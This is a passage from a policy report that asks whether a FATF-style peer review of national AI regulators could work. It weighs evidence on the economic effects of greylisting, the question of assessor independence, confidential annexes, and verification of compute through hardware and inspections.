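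| Proposal | What it takes from the FATF | Grades for results | Source of pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trager and colleagues | Reviews of whole countries, including enforcement | Likely | Limits on trade in AI products and chips |
| Ho and colleagues | Common standards, help in adopting them, and perhaps monitoring | Not proposed | Access to AI or computing power, and possibly import limits |
| Egan and Heim | Customer checks, and a body that shares information on risks | Not proposed | The threat of withholding chips |
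| SCSP | Peer review of national regulators | Not proposed | Businesses and investors avoiding risky countries |
| Shankar | Growth from the G7 outwards, specialised national units and regional bodies | Not proposed; Shankar doubts that the FATF's assessments and lists transfer easily | Possibly limits on access to AI or cloud services |

Some similar arrangements now exist, such as the network of testing institutes and the Hiroshima reporting framework, though not necessarily because of these proposals. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an American executive order required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers in October 2023, but another order revoked it in January 2025.

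A new organisation may be harder to create than these proposals suggest. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of 49 proposals for new AI bodies, notes that governments often extend an existing institution instead. The network of testing institutes might therefore be a more realistic host for a first review.

### What greylisting does to a country's finances

The FATF's greylist is a public list of countries that have strategic deficiencies and have agreed to fix them under increased monitoring. The FATF updates it three times a year. It also keeps a blacklist of countries that do not cooperate, and asks other states to take measures against them. It does not ask for sanctions or even extra checks on greylisted countries, as Transparency International's *Impact of FATF grey listing* points out.

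The financial harm comes largely from decisions by private banks and investors. A bank in a small country often cannot send dollars abroad itself, so it holds an account with a large foreign bank, its correspondent, which makes the payment. After the country is greylisted, the correspondent may spend more on checking these payments or decide the business is no longer worth the cost. Investors may also treat the list as a quick guide to risk.

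Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, studied 81 mostly emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017, including 28 that the FATF had greylisted. They used machine learning to choose control variables from 2,842 candidates, such as interest rates and credit ratings. They estimate that greylisting reduced capital inflows by 7.6% of GDP, with a 95% interval of about 4.6% to 10.5%. For comparison, only a quarter of emerging and developing economies had a larger quarterly fall during the global financial crisis.

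The estimate depends on which quarters count as part of the event. Kida and Paetzold included three quarters on either side of the announcement. With only one quarter on either side, the estimate falls to 4.8%. A longer window captures investors who react early or late, but it also captures more of the country's other problems.

In *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, an Inter-American Development Bank working paper, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026) tried to separate the effect of the listing itself from that of the bad news that precedes it. They found that inflows fell by 1.3% to 2.6% of quarterly GDP. For a country with an annual GDP of $100 billion, that is about $325 million to $650 million a quarter, compared with $1.9 billion under Kida and Paetzold's main estimate. After a country left the list, only 40–70% of the lost inflows returned, perhaps because banks are slow to rebuild relationships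 they have ended.

Other evidence is mixed. Kida and Paetzold cite Collin, Cook and Soramaki, who found in payment records that greylisted countries received 7–10% fewer payments from abroad but did not consistently send fewer. They also cite Kudrle, who found little systematic effect on bank flows in 38 tax havens. In *FATF blacklists don't work the way you think they do*, Case-Ruchala and Nance (2020) re-ran models that had seemed to show investors leaving listed countries. Lagarda and Verastegui cite a later version of this work as evidence that the results depend on which countries are included and how a listing is defined.

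Some countries do well despite being on the list. IBON's *PH exits FATF grey list*, an article from a Philippine research group, reports that the United Arab Emirates attracted high levels of foreign investment during its two years on the list, and that Panama increased its banking relationships. Lagarda and Verastegui found the largest effects in emerging and developing economies and in those most open to trade and foreign capital. Greylisting therefore probably reduces inflows in many countries, but the size of the effect is uncertain and varies between countries.

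### Growth and aid

The evidence on growth is weaker. *Estimating Money Laundering's Costs* (Nershi 2024) compared countries on an earlier FATF blacklist with a weighted mix of other countries chosen to resemble them (synthetic control). Blacklisting significantly reduced GDP per person in some countries. News of major money-laundering cases had no significant effect on countries' economies, and banks did not lose money after news of an investigation. If this is right, governments and banks have more to fear from the FATF than from money-laundering scandals.

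The economist Naafey Sardar used the same technique to estimate that greylisting cost Pakistan more than $38 billion in GDP between 2008 and 2019, according to *Research shows that FATF grey-listing from 2008 to 2019 has caused losses*, a commentary by EFSAS, a think tank openly hostile to Pakistan's government. Sardar's estimate may still be right, but the effect of a listing is hard to separate from that of Pakistan's other problems over eleven years. *Economic impact of FATF Greylisting* (2024), another statistical study, warns against treating a correlation between listings and economic changes as proof that one caused the other.

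Lagarda and Verastegui cite research by De Koker and colleagues that links greylisting to less official aid and less lending by international institutions. U4, an anti-corruption research centre, notes that other governments and businesses decide for themselves how to react to a listing, which puts countries that rely on foreign aid and investment at particular risk.

### Whether pressure improves results

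A government losing money has a reason to satisfy the FATF, but it may be able to do so without reducing crime. Lagarda and Verastegui state that their findings concern financial pressure and do not show that greylisting reduces money laundering. They also cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap developing countries in cycles of superficial compliance.

Many countries leave the FATF's grey list within five years, according to Transparency International. Leaving shows that they satisfied the FATF, but some later return. Insight Threat Intelligence's *Terrorist Financing Developments You Shouldn't Miss from FATF* reports that the FATF greylisted Bosnia and Herzegovina in June 2026, after an earlier listing from 2016 to 2018. The country may have let its earlier reforms lapse, or the FATF may have found different faults.

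New laws seem to have better results against terrorism than listings do. *Measuring the Impact of Counter-Terrorism Financing Legislation on Terrorist Activity* (Davis, 2024) found fewer attacks, deaths and injuries after countries adopted the international convention against terrorist financing. But *Greylisted and Red Flags*, from Davis's consultancy Insight Threat Intelligence, reports preliminary evidence that terrorism was still increasing three years after countries were placed on a FATF list.

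Neither result shows what caused the change. A country that joins the convention may also improve its police, and the FATF may list a country because terrorism there is already getting worse. The field experiments on shell companies give some evidence that pressure works, because the strictest providers were in tax havens, which fear being blacklisted.

Greylisting can also harm people who have no influence over their government's grades. An article in Just Security, an online publication on law and security, reports that international donors and banks sometimes classify a whole greylisted country as high-risk and suddenly slow or stop payments. This can leave a local charity without money even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing. The article also describes fear and confusion among civil society groups.

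States that set up an AI review could reduce this harm by offering help before imposing penalties. Trager and colleagues describe an aviation case in which ICAO staff and experts from four countries trained officials on site after ICAO audited the Kyrgyz Republic in 2016, and other countries donated courses. An AI testing institute that missed most planted faults might also benefit more from six months with experienced foreign testers than from a public warning. If its government refused the help or ignored the advice, other states would have a better reason to apply pressure.

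### Pressure on the states that host developers

Most leading AI developers are in the United States and China, so a review that could press only smaller countries would miss much of the danger. The FATF has faced a similar complaint. Afronomicslaw (2024), a site on international economic law and Africa, pointed out that the FATF had not listed Singapore, Hong Kong, Luxembourg or Japan, although all four were among the top five suppliers of financial secrecy. This adds to the suspicion that wealthy countries get gentler treatment, but it does not prove favouritism, because financial secrecy is not the same as poor control of money laundering.

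AI also has no equivalent of the correspondent bank. A bank that deals with a greylisted country may face trouble with its own regulator, but a company that buys an AI service from a country with weak oversight usually faces no such risk. Governments would have to create that pressure themselves, and their best tool is probably access to their markets.

The pressure to join would depend on how many markets took part. Suppose a country's AI companies make $10 billion a year in profit abroad, and meeting the standard would cost them $1 billion a year. If they make $4 billion of that profit in participating states, the country would lose more by staying out than by joining. If they make only $500 million there, joining would cost it more than staying out. The European Union could create some pressure by itself, but a group of small countries probably could not.

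Import bans would also be hard to enforce. Customs officers can inspect a shipment of toys but cannot easily tell whether the company that designed the toys used an uncertified model. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. A narrower rule, such as barring public hospitals and ministries from buying uncertified models, would be easier to apply but would put less pressure on developers.

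Chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies. By comparison, the sensitive nuclear goods that exporting states control each have six to 59 manufacturers. Belfield would let only states with certified oversight import the most advanced chips.

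Withholding chips would work better against most countries than against the United States, which controls much of the supply. The Netherlands and Japan control some of the equipment that chipmakers need, but they might be reluctant to withhold it from an ally over a poor grade. Denying chips to a country without frontier developers could hurt its hospitals and universities while doing little to make the leading models safer.

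Powerful states might join voluntarily if they had a say in the standards and could see that their rivals were following them. Trager and colleagues suggest reserving board seats for the states with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does for nuclear technology. But the states with the most to lose from a strict standard would then help to write it. They should at least be barred from voting on their own reports, as FATF members already are.

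### Finding independent assessors

Many people who understand frontier models well have worked for a developer or depend on one for access. This is true even of people who have proposed oversight. Ho and colleagues' paper had eleven authors, five of whom worked for Google DeepMind or OpenAI as staff or contractors, and two of Trager's eleven co-authors worked for Microsoft. Their advice may be sound, but a government that received a low grade could easily object to assessors with such ties.

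SCSP would give companies a formal role in its forum. Companies above a certain size would be full voting members, and states together would have twice as many votes as companies. Each state would have at least one vote, with its total depending on how many of these companies it hosts. SCSP would limit companies to a minority share of the budget because private funding could make the forum seem captured.

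The voting rule may be a bigger problem than the money. Suppose the members are 20 states and 12 equally weighted companies. One state hosts seven of the companies, a second hosts three, two others host one each, and the remaining 16 host none and have the minimum of one vote each. The first state would have 7 of the 28 state votes, or about 17% of all votes, and its companies would have another 19%. Together they would have 36% of the votes on standards. Companies could instead give evidence and comment on drafts without voting.

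A standing team would help with both the shortage and the conflicts of interest. Suppose 30 states each agree to be reviewed every three years by six assessors. That makes ten reviews and 60 assessor places to fill each year. If most assessors took part only once, as in the FATF's third round, the organisers would have to train dozens of newcomers every year. Twenty permanent assessors who each did two reviews a year could fill 40 of the places, and national regulators would need to lend people for only 20.

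Permanent assessors would gain experience and could depend less on developers for their next job. The organisers could publish the assessors' past employers and funding, and bar them from reviewing a country if they had recently worked for one of its developers. Two of the six people on each team would still be peers, who know what a regulator can realistically do. But the team would need good salaries, and countries would have to agree on who hires and dismisses its members.

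### Secret evidence and ageing standards

Assessors might learn how to build or attack an advanced model while checking whether a regulator had tested it properly. Trager and colleagues warn that some states could use a monitoring body to obtain rivals' technology, so they propose that national regulators inspect companies and the international body review the regulators' work. This protects secrets but lets a regulator choose what to show the international body.

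One remedy is to put sensitive details in a confidential annex for a small number of officials. A few assessors with security clearance would choose and read the test files and write the annex, while the public report would give the grade and the main reasons.

The IAEA has used similar precautions. After the Gulf War revealed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, it began to consider intelligence from member states. It had staff sign confidentiality agreements, limited how many people saw the material and punished leaks. States could also brief the agency's director general privately. Trager and colleagues think such measures would help, but expect states at the technological frontier to withhold some information anyway.

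Some useful evidence is less sensitive. Assessors can check whether a model helps with a terrorist attack without knowing how the developer trained it, and they can confirm the date of a repair without seeing the model's code. If a country withholds the more sensitive evidence, assessors could mark the outcome "not shown" and count that against the country, as the FATF does with missing evidence.

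Standards can also become outdated during a review. Ho and colleagues cited evidence in 2023 that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance was falling about tenfold every two years. At that rate, a model that takes 10^25 operations to train at the start of a six-year round would take 10^22 by the end. A fixed threshold of 10^25 would miss models just as capable as those it was meant to cover.

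States could keep the outcomes fixed and put technical details in an annex that an expert panel revises every few months. "Developers correct failures" would probably remain a sensible outcome for years, while a list of required attacks might be outdated within a year. Assessors could also grade how quickly a regulator adapts, for example by checking how long it takes to add a newly published attack to its tests. Frequent revisions would make grades harder to compare, so each report would need to state which version of the annex the assessors used.

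### Inspection and technical verification

Peer review depends on the cooperation of the country under review, so a government that wanted to hide a training run could leave it off the register and out of every file. Better assessors could not fix this. Some researchers would therefore prefer international inspections, or technical checks that do not rely on what a government reports.

Belfield proposes an agency modelled on the IAEA. It would begin with model evaluations and agreed safeguards, then monitor compliance and eventually try out inspections of data centres. Large training runs need many chips and a lot of electricity, so they are harder to hide than most regulatory failures. Inspectors could therefore find evidence that interviews with regulators would not produce.

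Trager and colleagues doubt that the nuclear model would work well for AI. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, IAEA inspections verify only declarations by states without nuclear weapons, whereas an AI agency would have to inspect the most powerful states. The IAEA can refer violations to the UN Security Council, but that process is slow and political. Inspectors inside private AI companies would also be more likely to learn trade secrets than assessors who visit a regulator.

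Technical checks could make inspections less intrusive. Ansari rated 20 methods that use computer hardware to monitor AI development, verify claims about it or enforce limits. Some are ready now. Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, for billing. Software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95% accuracy in tests where nobody tries to disguise the workload.

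Even 95% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose a country's data centres run 10,000 large jobs in a year, of which 100 are AI training. If the software is right 95% of the time about both kinds, it flags 95 of the training runs and 495 other jobs, so about five out of six alarms are false. A developer that disguised its training could make the results worse. Inspectors would need other evidence before accusing anyone.

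The methods a treaty would most need are the least developed. One is a meter built into each chip to count its calculations. Ansari cites an estimate that these meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. Governments would therefore wait at least five and a half years for a system that many of the more ambitious treaty proposals depend on.

Even a working meter would measure only computing, so it could show that a developer had trained a large model but not whether the regulator had found the model's flaws or made sure the developer fixed them. Peer review is better suited to those questions, and inspection and verification to agreements that states have a strong reason to cheat on, such as a limit on the size of training runs.

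The two approaches could also support each other. Technical records could help assessors check a country's register of high-risk models. Suppose cloud and electricity records pointed to 14 large training runs in a country whose authority knew of 11. The assessors would have three specific cases to investigate.
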